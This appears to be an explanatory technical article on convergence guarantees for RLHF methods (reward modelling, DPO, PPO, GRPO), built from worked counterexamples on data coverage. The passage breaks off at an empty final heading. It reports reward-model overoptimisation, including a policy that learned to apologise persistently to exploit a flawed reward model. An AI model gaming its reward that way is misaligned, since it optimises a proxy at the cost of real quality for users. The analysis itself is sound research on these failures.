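# Convergence guarantees in reinforcement learning from human feedback, and why popular methods can fail when preference data is sparse

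## Preference training, data coverage and the meanings of convergence

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements about which of two responses is better. Developers apply it late in training, once a model can write. Most people can say which of two summaries or answers they prefer, even though nobody has a formula for a good one. RLHF covers a family of algorithms, including Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which recur throughout the literature.

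These algorithms work well in practice, but no general proof shows that they end at a good model. Much of the difficulty comes from the data, because a set of human comparisons covers only a small fraction of the responses a language model could give. Depending on which responses are missing, both plain reward maximisation and DPO can provably end far from the best model. Theorists have designed other algorithms that have such guarantees, but each guarantee holds only under certain conditions, and each algorithm has its own data or computation requirements.

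### From human choices to a reward model

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Here the policy is the language model, which gives each prompt x a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses y. Preference training starts from a reference policy, π_ref, usually a model that the developer has already fine-tuned on demonstrations of good answers. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Theorists mostly treat the whole response as one choice instead. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, call this simplification reasonable because the only change from one token to the next is that the text gets longer.

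The developer then collects comparisons. For each prompt, the reference policy (or some other source) produces two responses, and a person picks the better one. TL;DR, short for "too long; didn't read", is a widely used dataset of Reddit posts with human comparisons of their summaries. The post is the prompt, two candidate summaries are the responses, and the label records which summary the person chose. The dataset is a list of triples (x, y_w, y_l), where x is the prompt, y_w is the winning response and y_l is the losing one.

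To get from choices to numbers, nearly everyone assumes the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that each response has a true reward r(x, y) and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the difference:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 2 wins 88% of the time. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, trace the formula to older work on how people choose, in which the labeller perceives each reward plus some random noise and picks whichever looks larger.

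Under the Bradley–Terry model, adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of the probabilities, so comparisons reveal only differences between rewards, not their absolute level. The model also rules out cycles, in which people choose one summary over a second, the second over a third, and the third over the first. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) points out that human preferences do contain such cycles and that annotators disagree with one another. Proofs that assume Bradley–Terry therefore apply only to the extent that preferences fit the model.

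The reward model is a second model, often itself a language model, that outputs a score for a prompt and response. The developer fits it by maximum likelihood, which means minimising the average over the dataset of

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

A pair adds 0.13 to the loss if the reward model scores the winner 2 points above the loser, and 2.13 if it scores the winner 2 points below. The loss does not include responses that appear in no pair, so the reward model's scores for them come from generalisation alone.

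### The objective, and how DPO follows from it

The next step is to change the policy so that it earns more reward without straying too far from where it began. The standard objective, to be maximised over π, is

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

with the average taken over prompts and over responses drawn from π. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), again over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. The coefficient β sets the price of parting.

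The penalty is there because the reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement. Lambert, in *Lecture 3*, of a course on RLHF, warns that without it the policy can find degenerate or repetitive text that the reward model happens to score highly. The general name for this is overoptimisation: the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls. What theorists want to bound is therefore suboptimality under the true reward, the value of the best policy minus the value of the policy that training produced. (Song and colleagues count the KL cost as part of a policy's value; other work counts reward alone.)

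For a fixed reward the objective has an exact solution. Take one prompt and define

π⋆(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. A line of algebra turns the objective into β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π⋆). The first term does not depend on π and the KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum is at π = π⋆. The best policy is the reference policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward. Nobody can compute it directly for a language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response.

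DPO, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues released in 2023, gets round this by reading the formula backwards. Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, gives the derivation in full, but it is short. Solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π⋆(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The awkward term β log Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only differences in reward, so the term cancels. Put the remaining expression into the reward model's loss, with the policy under training in place of π⋆, and the result is the DPO loss, the average over the dataset of

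−log σ( β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ).

The developer can minimise the DPO loss with ordinary gradient descent, without a separate reward model or sampling. Lambert stresses that DPO still learns an implicit reward, equal to β times the log-ratio of the policy to the reference.

The exponential can make these policies extreme even when reward differences are modest. With β = 0.1, a reward difference of 1, which gives a 73% win rate, multiplies the odds of the higher-reward response over the other by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

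The derivation also assumes that π can be any policy and that the formula for π⋆ applies to every response, including those no labeller saw. The loss, however, involves only the responses in the dataset.

### PPO, GRPO and what developers report using

PPO optimizes the objective by sampling responses from the current policy, estimating how much better or worse each token turned out than expected, and raising or lowering the token's probability accordingly. Clipping stops the update from pushing a probability further once it has moved by about 10 to 20% in the intended direction. An additional trained model, the critic, estimates what to expect, so PPO keeps four models in memory (policy, critic, reference and reward model).

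GRPO retains PPO's clipping but removes the critic. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, then subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four responses score 0.8, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5, the mean is 0.55 and the standard deviation is about 0.18, so the best response gets a signal of about 1.4 and the worst gets about −1.4.

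DPO in this form is offline because it learns from a fixed set of comparisons. PPO and GRPO are online because they sample from the current policy during training. In the standard set-up, a reward model scores those samples, so online sampling adds no new human labels. Some other methods do collect new labels during training, and that difference greatly affects what one can prove.

Developers published recipes using all three algorithms in 2025 and 2026. *WildTrace* (2026), a paper on detecting training data, lists supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning as the usual ingredients, with GRPO a widely used choice for reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the Allen Institute for AI's open model, documents DPO data and then reinforcement learning built on GRPO. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes DPO straight after supervised fine-tuning, for models of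 8 and 32 billion parameters. OpenAI sells DPO as a service, which *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) reports using to fine-tune GPT-4.1 mini. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a February 2025 open replication of a reasoning model, used plain PPO, according to *Lecture 5* of Lambert's course.

Leading developers now use DPO less. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, date the change to DeepSeek R1 in January 2025, which made large-scale reinforcement learning with GRPO central to post-training. By mid-2026 several developers, including DeepSeek and NVIDIA, were training a set of specialist models and then merging them by distillation, in which a single student model samples its own responses and learns to match the relevant specialist's token probabilities. In the Interconnects podcast *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Timbers tells Lambert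 that nearly everyone except Olmo has dropped DPO and that preferences now enter through the reward in the reinforcement learning stage. Lambert guesses that DPO mainly fixes small flaws that a more refined recipe doesn't have. Timbers suspects that fashion is also a factor, since NVIDIA kept a traditional RLHF stage in Nemotron 3 Super and saw large gains from it. Both are talking about developers who publish their methods, and it is harder to know what closed laboratories do.

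Much of this newer reinforcement learning uses no human preferences. In mathematics and programming, a checker can verify the answer, so the reward is correct, or nearly correct, by construction. Lambert observes that developers often weaken or remove the KL penalty in that case, but he considers the penalty critical when the reward model is learned. The guarantees discussed here concern learned rewards.

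### Three questions in one

"Does it converge?" can mean at least three things, and papers that advertise convergence do not always mean the same one.

Convergence may refer to optimisation, meaning whether the training loop reaches the optimum of its own objective, given the data and the loss. For DPO, this means whether gradient descent finds the minimum of the DPO loss. With neural networks it may not, because the loss is not a convex function of the weights. Zeng and colleagues note, for the simpler case of supervised fine-tuning, that exact minimisation is out of reach for neural network policies, and that they know of no study of how the remaining error affects performance. Reaching the optimum also doesn't show that the objective was worth optimising, since the loop can find the best policy for a badly fitted reward model.

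Convergence may also be a statistical question about whether the learned policy approaches the best one as the amount of data grows. Theorists studying this question usually assume that the optimisation succeeds and ask how suboptimality shrinks with the number n of comparisons. Their bounds often scale like √(C/n), where C measures how poorly the data covers the relevant responses. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, caution against treating everything except n as a harmless constant, since that constant may be exponentially large. If C is 10,000 instead of 1, reaching the same bound takes 10,000 times as much data.

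Convergence can also be a question about computation. Some procedures with excellent statistical guarantees require a search through every policy in a class, which no computer could carry out for a large model. Jiang and Xie call such procedures information-theoretic. Other algorithms fall between these and the fully practical ones. They are efficient if they are given a solver for a hard subproblem, such as finding the worst reward function consistent with the data. Whether such a solver exists for neural networks is often an open question.

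One should ask for all three answers because they are fairly independent. An algorithm may provably reach its own optimum without approaching the best policy, or it may provably approach the best policy but require more computation than anyone has.

### Measuring what the data leaves out

Suppose a reference policy assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.0999 and 0.0001 to three responses, A, B and C, and the developer draws 1,000 pairs from it. Among those 2,000 draws, A appears about 1,800 times and B about 200 times. C appears 0.2 times on average, so roughly four in five such datasets contain no example of it. About 810 of the pairs contain A twice and so are uninformative, and only about 180 compare A with B.

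The usual measure of coverage is the largest ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over prompts and responses, which compares how often a policy gives a response with how often the data contains it. If the pairs come from a distribution μ other than the reference policy, μ replaces π_ref. A large ratio means poor coverage. Some papers instead average the ratio over the policy's own responses, so an unusual response counts for less if the policy rarely gives it.

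| Policy | Largest ratio | Average ratio | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1.11 | 1.11 | 0.105 |
| Always B | 10.0 | 10.0 | 2.30 |
| Always C | 10,000 | 10,000 | 9.21 |
| C with probability 1%, otherwise like the reference | 100 | 1.98 | 0.036 |

Global coverage requires the ratio to stay below some constant for every policy the method could output. Jiang and Xie call it all-policy coverage. If the method could output any policy, the constant is one over the smallest probability that the reference policy gives to any response, which is 10,000 here. For real language models the constant is enormous. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and the model could write much less likely responses.

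Single-policy coverage, which papers often call single-policy concentrability, requires the data to cover only the policy to be matched. That policy need not be the best one. If the data covers some decent policy well, the learned policy is guaranteed to be nearly as good as that one. The 1,000 pairs may therefore be adequate for competing with "always A" but useless for competing with "always C".

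How well the data covers the optimum of the RLHF objective depends on β. Suppose the true rewards of A, B and C are 1, 0 and 2. With β = 1, π⋆ puts 0.03% on C, and the largest ratio is 2.9. With β = 0.1, it puts 71% on C, and the ratio is about 7,100. A weak penalty can therefore move the optimum to responses about which the data contains nothing.

Coverage within a KL ball lies between the global and single-policy conditions. Song and colleagues fix a radius ε and require the ratio to stay below a constant for every policy whose KL divergence from the reference is at most ε. Policies outside this ball don't matter if the algorithm keeps its KL divergence within ε. The last row of the table shows the weakness of this condition. A policy that gives C one time in a hundred has a smaller KL divergence from the reference than "always A" does, yet its ratio at C is 100. A ball just wide enough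 to hold "always A" contains policies with ratios of up to about 235. KL divergence is an average, so a rare response adds little to it, even if the data covers that response badly. Song and colleagues note that the constant for the ball is always finite but can be exponentially large, so they assume it is reasonably small.

Feature coverage drops the requirement that the dataset contain the responses themselves. Suppose the reward is a linear function of some list of features φ(x, y), such as length or the number of facts a summary keeps. Then the data has to pin down the weights on those features, and a response nobody has seen may still have a predictable reward. Jiang and Xie measure this by the largest value, over directions u in feature space, of

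(uᵀ Σ_π u) / (uᵀ Σ_D u),

where Σ_π is the average of φφᵀ over the policy's responses and Σ_D the same average over the data. Let A, B and C have a single feature with values 1, 2 and 3. The coefficient for "always C" falls from 10,000 to 6.9. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so for preference data the more apt calculation uses differences between features, and for the step from A to C it gives about 22. Either way, comparing A with B teaches something about C. The price is the assumption: if the reward is not in fact linear in the features, the extrapolation may be worthless.

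All of these measure a given dataset, whereas coverability is a property of the problem. It is the best coverage that any data distribution could give. Formally, each distribution μ has a largest ratio π(y|x)/μ(y|x) that any policy π in the class reaches, and coverability is the smallest such value over all μ. For a single prompt, it equals the sum, over responses, of the highest probability that any policy in the class gives that response.

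If every policy over A, B and C is allowed, coverability is 3, which the developer could achieve by drawing the three responses equally often. If the class contains only the reference policy and the policy that gives C 1% of the time, coverability is 1.01, even though data from the reference policy has a coefficient of 100 for the same class. A gap like that means the poor coverage comes from the dataset rather than the problem, so choosing which responses to label can help. But coverability can also be large. For a class that includes every deterministic policy for writing a long response, it equals the number of possible long responses, so no data distribution can cover the class well.

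A pessimistic algorithm scores a policy by the lowest reward consistent with the data, so "always C", which has almost no evidence behind it, would score near the bottom of the possible range. This suits offline training, where the aim, as Jiang and Xie put it for the general case, is to stay within the current data distribution. An optimistic algorithm uses the highest reward consistent with the data, so C would look attractive until someone tried it. This suits online training with new labels, because a few comparisons involving C would either confirm the high reward or rule it out.

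## A four-response problem where more comparisons do not help

The simplest way to use human comparisons is to fit a reward model and then choose the policy that scores highest under it. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that if the true reward is a linear function of known features, the fitted reward model converges to the true one, as long as the measure of error gives more weight to whatever the data covers. But it also proves that in one problem with four responses, the policy that maximises the fitted reward has an expected suboptimality of at least 0.1 for every sample size above 1.

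### One unlucky comparison

Three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 0 and −1, are enough to show the mechanism. One comparison is between A and C, and all the others are between A and B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, C beats A with probability σ(−2) ≈ 0.119.

If C wins, the only evidence about C is that it beat A, the best response. The loss for that pair, −log σ(r_C − r_A), keeps falling as r_C rises, so maximum likelihood raises r_C to whatever upper bound the developer has set. The policy then chooses C every time and loses 1 − (−1) = 2 in reward. The expected loss in reward is therefore about 0.119 × 2 = 0.24, and a million more comparisons of A with B won't reduce it, because they contain no information about C.

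More comparisons of A with C would help. With three of them, C wins at least two with probability 0.039, and the expected loss drops to 0.08. With nine, the expected loss is 0.004.

The four-response problem holds C at a single comparison while everything else grows, which real data collection doesn't do. Zhu and colleagues' construction has the same limitation, because its sampling plan changes with n so that the informative pair appears exactly once. If the pairs came from a fixed distribution, C would appear more often as n grew, and the failure would eventually go away. But for a language model, this can take a very large number of comparisons, because there are so many possible responses that a dataset of any realistic size contains many that appear only once and omits vastly more.

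### The four-response construction

In Zhu and colleagues' problem, each response has three features, and its reward is the inner product of those features with a weight vector θ. The true weights are θ* = (−1, 0.1, 0.9). The developer knows only that the weights sum to zero and that their vector's length is at most 2.

| Response | Features | True reward | Estimated reward if a₂ beats a₃ (large n) |
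|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | 1.36 |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The dataset has n − 1 comparisons of a₁ with a₂ and one of a₂ with a₃. Since a₁ and a₂ differ only in the second feature, their comparisons are enough to estimate θ₂ accurately. But a₂ and a₃ differ only in the first, so the estimate of θ₁ depends on a single comparison. The worse response, a₂, wins that comparison with probability σ(−1), or 0.27. When it does, maximum likelihood makes θ₁ as large as the limit on the length of θ allows, about 1.36, although the true value is −1.

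A positive θ₁ puts a₁ above a₄ and a₂ above a₃. The policy therefore picks a₁ or a₂ and loses at least 1, which makes the expected loss about 0.27 for large n. Zhu and colleagues' proof also controls the estimate of θ₂, which requires more than 500 comparisons, and gives 0.13. The sign of θ₁ alone is nearly always enough, and using only the sign gives at least 0.26, even for small samples.

The reward model converges all the same because of how the theorem measures error. Write x for the difference between the two responses' features in a pair, and Σ_D for the average of xxᵀ over the dataset. The error is

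√((θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ Σ_D (θ̂ − θ*)),

which is the root-mean-square error in the predicted reward difference, over the pairs in the dataset. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most a constant times √((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n)), where d is the number of features. The constant γ shrinks exponentially as the range of allowed rewards widens.

In the four-response problem, the estimate of θ₁ is off by 2.36, but only one pair in n depends on θ₁, so the mistake adds only 2.36/√n to the weighted error. That is 0.075 at n = 1,000 and 0.0075 at n = 100,000. A developer who tested the reward model on fresh comparisons of a₁ with a₂ would find nothing wrong. But the policy isn't limited to the pairs in the dataset, and maximising the estimated reward favours responses whose reward the model overestimates. Zhu and colleagues also simulated the problem with n from 10 to 500, repeating it 100 times at each size,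 and found that the policy remained poor even as the weighted error shrank with larger n.

### Scoring each policy by its worst case

A single win is weak evidence. At 95% confidence, the true rate at which C beats A could be as low as 5%, which under Bradley–Terry would put C's reward 2.9 below A's. A developer who used that figure instead of the best fit would stay with A.

Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic estimator applies this idea to linear rewards. It builds a confidence set around the same maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂, containing every allowed θ whose weighted distance from θ̂ is at most f, the error bound above. The set is an ellipsoid (cut off by the limits on θ), thin in the directions that many comparisons inform and long in the others. It contains the true weights with probability at least 1 − δ.

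For each policy, the algorithm then works out the lowest expected reward that any θ in the ellipsoid would give. Linear rewards make this easy, because there is a formula:

lower bound = (φ_π − v)ᵀθ̂ − f · √((φ_π − v)ᵀ(Σ_D + λI)⁻¹(φ_π − v)).

Here φ_π is the average feature vector of the policy's responses, and λ is a small number that keeps the matrix invertible. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so the formula measures rewards relative to a reference vector v. Zhu and colleagues recommend using the most common feature vector in the data for v. The algorithm then chooses the policy with the highest lower bound.

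Let v be the features of a₃, let λ be negligible, and set f = 3/√n, which is wide enough to include the true weights even after the unlucky comparison. The rewards of a₁ and a₂ depend on θ₁, so both have a penalty of about 3 however large n is. The penalty for a₄ is only about 3/√n. At n = 10,000, the lower bounds for a₁ to a₄ are −1.54, −1.64, 0 and 0.07, so the algorithm picks a₄, the best response. At n = 100, the bound for a₄ is −0.2, so the algorithm picks a₃, whose reward is 0.1 lower than that of a₄.

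No comparison in the data includes a₄. Feature coverage still lets the algorithm estimate its value, because a₄ differs from a₃ in the same way that a₁ differs from a₂, and the data contains that difference n − 1 times.

If the confidence set contains the truth, the chosen policy's true value is at least its lower bound. That bound is at least as high as the best policy's, because the algorithm picks the policy with the highest lower bound. The best policy's lower bound is below its true value by at most 2f times the square-root factor in the formula, evaluated at the best policy's features. The chosen policy's suboptimality is therefore at most this amount. Since f shrinks like 1/√n, so does this general guarantee, provided the square-root factor stays bounded.

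The guarantee therefore needs only single-policy coverage, here in feature space, because overestimates of bad policies never enter the chain.

Zhu and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. Let Λ be the largest value allowed for the square-root factor. For more than six features and a large enough n, every algorithm has some problem within that limit on which its suboptimality is at least a constant times Λ√(d/n). In the worst case, then, halving the suboptimality takes four times as much data with any method.

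### Neural networks and the KL penalty

The formula works because the features are fixed. Zhu and colleagues in effect assume that the developer trains only the last layer of the reward model, though they note that the features could also change in OpenAI's InstructGPT, their main example. Once the whole network can change, the weights that fit the data no longer form an ellipsoid. To find a policy's worst case, the developer must then train a reward model to give that policy the lowest score the data permit, and repeat this for every candidate policy. That search is non-convex, so it is not guaranteed to find the true minimum.

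Zhu and colleagues' error bound is also weaker for nonlinear rewards, because it includes an extra term that depends on the curvature of the reward function and doesn't shrink as n grows. They leave open how to remove this term, and later work on general reward models uses a different approach.

They suggest the KL penalty that developers already use as a practical alternative, and they say their analysis gives a theoretical rationale for it. That rationale supports only the general idea of discouraging rare responses. How well the penalty works depends on β, as the A, B and C problem shows. Suppose C has won its one comparison and the upper bound puts its estimated reward 2 above A's. Let the reference policy give C 0.1% of the time and divide the rest equally between A and B. With β = 1, the policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective gives C about 1% of the time. With β = 0.3 it gives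 C 60% of the time, and with β = 0.1 almost always.

So the KL penalty protects against a reward error only if β is large enough for that error, and the developer doesn't know how large the error is. The pessimistic penalty shrinks as relevant comparisons accumulate. But a KL penalty with a fixed β restrains the policy just as much after a million comparisons of A with B as after a hundred, even where the data would justify a bigger change. The KL penalty also grows only with the logarithm of π/π_ref, so a later algorithm, χPO, uses a steeper penalty. Finally, the KL penalty measures distance from the reference policy, which is not always the policy that generated the compared responses.

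### Overoptimisation in language models

Real preference training differs from the four-response problem in many ways. For example, the policy doesn't jump straight to the maximum of the reward model, and neural networks generalise between responses. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether real training fails in a similar way, but this is hard to test because nobody can look up the true reward of a response.

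Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, got round this by using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of a human. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of them. They tracked the gold score as they optimised a policy against each proxy. The two optimisation methods were PPO and best-of-n, which samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

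The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score continued to rise. With d = √KL as the distance from the starting policy, the gold score followed

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β are fitted constants (this β is unrelated to the KL penalty). The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), half the distance at which the whole gain has gone. Larger proxies and more data raised the gold score and reduced the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance.

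Two of their observations are relevant to Zhu and colleagues' argument. If the proxy were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would climb more slowly than the proxy but would never fall. It did fall, so the errors must be of some other kind. Poor coverage of the responses the policy moves towards would explain this, although the experiment doesn't isolate it as the cause.

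The KL penalty also did little in Gao and colleagues' experiments. At any distance from the starting policy, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, so its effect was like stopping training early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their hyperparameters. If it holds more widely, the penalty adds nothing for developers who can tell when to stop training, and other developers still have to guess β.

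The same pattern has since appeared in many settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and its relatives, which have no separate reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, finds overoptimisation in RLHF, DPO and selection at inference time, sometimes before the end of the first pass through the training data. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward comes from written lists of criteria. A policy trained on medical questions reached its highest gold score, 31.2%, at around step 240, then declined on that measure while the proxy score rose to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

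*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to score apologies highly. The policy learned to apologise persistently, and training collapsed. This may not be exactly the four-response failure, because a reward model can learn this error even from a dataset with plenty of apologies, if they tend to occur in responses that people prefer for other reasons.

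A small KL divergence does not guarantee safety either. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes GRPO training of a legal-reasoning model whose accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45, while the logged KL stayed below 0.01. The test set is small, and the reward did not come from human preferences. The logged KL is approximate, and if it is an average per token, as is common with GRPO, the divergence over a whole response is much larger. *DAPO* (2025), a recipe for training long chains of reasoning, drops the KL penalty, but it checks final answers instead of using a learned reward model.

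### How much more data buys

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons help but could not find a clean law for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model each response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, they prove that no policy can gain more than

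σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

over the reference policy, where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. A constructed dataset and policy come within a constant factor of this.

The log M term comes from picking the best response in the data. Because rewards are independent, a response that appears in no comparison has only an average expected reward, so the policy can gain only by choosing among the at most 2M responses that do appear. The best of m independent normal draws is roughly √(2 log m) standard deviations above the mean. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a 500-fold increase, raises the ceiling on reward by only 37%, from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations.

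This looks much worse than the pessimistic estimator's 1/√n rate, but the two results make opposite assumptions about unseen responses. The 1/√n rate assumes that rewards are linear in a few features, so each comparison gives information about every response. Here rewards are independent, so a comparison gives information only about the two responses compared, and there is always a better response that nobody has labelled. Language models presumably fall somewhere between these two cases.

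Aouad and colleagues tested the law over the same range of data, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. With noiseless labels, growth like √log M explained 97 to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score. For the smallest proxy, growth like log M fit almost equally well, so it is more certain that growth is slow than that it follows √log M. Growth like √M fit clearly worse in every setting. They tested best-of-n and an idealised version of KL-regularised training rather than PPO, and again used a reward model in place of people.

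If the law is right, the KL budget should grow like log M. Increasing the number of comparisons from 10,000 to a million would justify a budget only 50% larger. A policy that exceeds that budget risks overoptimisation.

### How far trained policies move from the data

Coverage bounds depend on density ratios, and the few published figures are very large. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) puts the average ratio between a policy in training and its starting point above exp(25), or about 7 × 10¹⁰. This figure comes from a graph in Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). The graph shows √KL, where KL is the average log ratio. The average ratio over the policy's own responses is at least the exponential of the average log ratio, so exp(25)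 is a lower limit and the true average may be far larger.

Ye and colleagues also considered using one model to write the responses for training another. They measured a KL divergence of 456.4 between Gemma-7B-it and Gemma-2B-it, two of Google's open models, over 15,000 prompts. The exponential of that is about 10¹⁹⁸. They conclude that the coverage coefficient probably becomes extremely large in realistic settings. With a coefficient C of 7 × 10¹⁰, a bound of the form √(C/n) doesn't fall below 1 until n, the number of comparisons, exceeds 70 billion.

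The KL penalty in Anthropic's run can hardly have substituted for pessimism. Its coefficient was 0.001, so even a KL divergence of 100, which training typically did not reach, would lower the reward by only 0.1 points, equivalent to the difference between winning 50% and 52.5% of comparisons. Anthropic's researchers thought the penalty might be completely unnecessary.

They did find signs of overoptimisation. They split their comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, and optimised policies against one of the two. The other model gave these policies similar scores early in training but lower scores later. The researchers attributed this to having too little data about high-scoring responses. To test this, they did two training runs with about 44,000 comparisons each. The first took all of them from the original dataset. The second kept about 15,000 of those and replaced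 the rest with comparisons of better responses, including some from policies already trained with RLHF. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second run's model, which suggests that the choice of responses to compare matters in practice as well as in four-response problems.

Still, both runs improved on their starting model. Preference training evidently works at density ratios where the bounds provide no guarantee, so coverage of whole responses must be a stricter condition than is necessary in practice.

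### A convergence proof that assumes feature coverage

In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) try to explain this success with a weaker condition. They object that earlier analyses require too much coverage and treat policy optimisation as a final step that is solved exactly. Their analysis follows the policy through training on n prompts and uses algorithmic stability, which measures how much the trained policy's value on any prompt can change when one training prompt is replaced with another. If the change is very small, the policy cannot have overfitted to particular prompts, and its performance in training is a good guide to its performance elsewhere.

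They prove that suboptimality, including the KL penalty, shrinks like 1/√n up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of prompts, and that the rate doesn't depend on the number of features. The result holds for policies that exactly optimise the training objective and, with enough steps, for gradient methods. Matching the 1/√n rate takes n² steps of full gradient ascent or n⁴ steps of the stochastic version, which for 10,000 prompts means 10⁸ or 10¹⁶ steps respectively.

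The policy's responses to the training prompts vary along certain directions in feature space. The feature coverage condition requires the features of any response to any prompt, seen or unseen, to lie almost entirely within those directions. The part outside them may be no larger than a constant times 1/n. A new kind of prompt would violate the condition if good answers to it depended on a feature that never varied in training. The constants in the bound also grow when responses vary only slightly along some direction, so the guarantee can be useless even when the condition holds.

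A more basic difference from Zhu and colleagues' theorem is that Li and colleagues assume the true rewards are available during training, so they learn no reward model from comparisons. They also assume that the rewards are linear in fixed features, and their n is the number of prompts. The damage in the four-response problem comes from one misleading label, which cannot occur if the algorithm sees the true reward, so the two results are compatible. Li and colleagues show that a policy trained on some prompts can do well on others when the reward is right, but their proof does not address whether the reward is right for responses that people rarely or never compared. Their experiments are small simulations with 24 and 32 features.

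## DPO and responses missing from the data

In the four-response problem, reward maximisation fails because one misleading comparison makes a rare response look good. DPO can fail even without misleading labels. Its loss depends only on the responses in the dataset, but a policy's probabilities must sum to one. If training lowers the probabilities of all the responses in the data, the probability of some response outside the data must rise. Song and colleagues used this fact in a three-response counterexample to show a difference between DPO and RLHF with a reward model.

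### The three-response counterexample

One prompt has three possible responses, y₁, y₂ and y₃. The reference policy generates the comparisons and never gives y₃, so y₃ never appears in the data.

DPO's implicit reward for a response is β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z, where Z is the normalising constant of the optimal policy. Song and colleagues assume that this implicit reward matches the true reward on y₁ and y₂ with a mean squared error of only ε. This assumption favours DPO, because it requires the absolute level of the reward to be nearly right, and comparisons only provide information about differences in reward.

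Now let the implicit reward be too low by exactly √ε on both responses. The mean squared error is then ε, as required, and for y₁ and y₂

β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z = r(y) − √ε.

The optimal policy π⋆ satisfies the same equation without the √ε, so

π(y) = π⋆(y) · exp(−√ε/β).

The optimal policy never gives y₃, so its probabilities for y₁ and y₂ sum to one. Those of π therefore sum to exp(−√ε/β), and the rest falls on y₃:

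π(y₃) = 1 − exp(−√ε/β).

With ε = 0.01 and β = 0.1, this is 63%. The table shows the case where y₁ has a reward of 0.1 and y₂ a reward of 0.

| Response | Reference policy | Optimal policy | Counterexample policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 50% | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| y₂ | 50% | 26.9% | 9.9% |
| y₃ | 0% | 0% | 63.2% |

The odds of y₁ over y₂ are 2.72 under both the optimal policy and the counterexample policy. The DPO loss depends only on those odds, so the two policies have the same loss, and more comparisons between y₁ and y₂ would not distinguish them.

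The leftover probability depends on √ε/β. Cutting ε to 0.0001 reduces it to 9.5%, as does raising β to 1 with ε at 0.01. With ε at 0.01 and β at 0.05, the β value Song and colleagues used in their experiments, it is 86%.

The reference policy never produces y₃, so the counterexample policy's KL divergence from it is infinite, and the KL penalty alone makes the RLHF objective minus infinity. Counting reward alone, the policy loses 63% of the difference between the optimal policy's average reward and the reward of y₃. The data contains no information about y₃, so this could be a large loss, a small loss or even a gain.

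### What the theorems require

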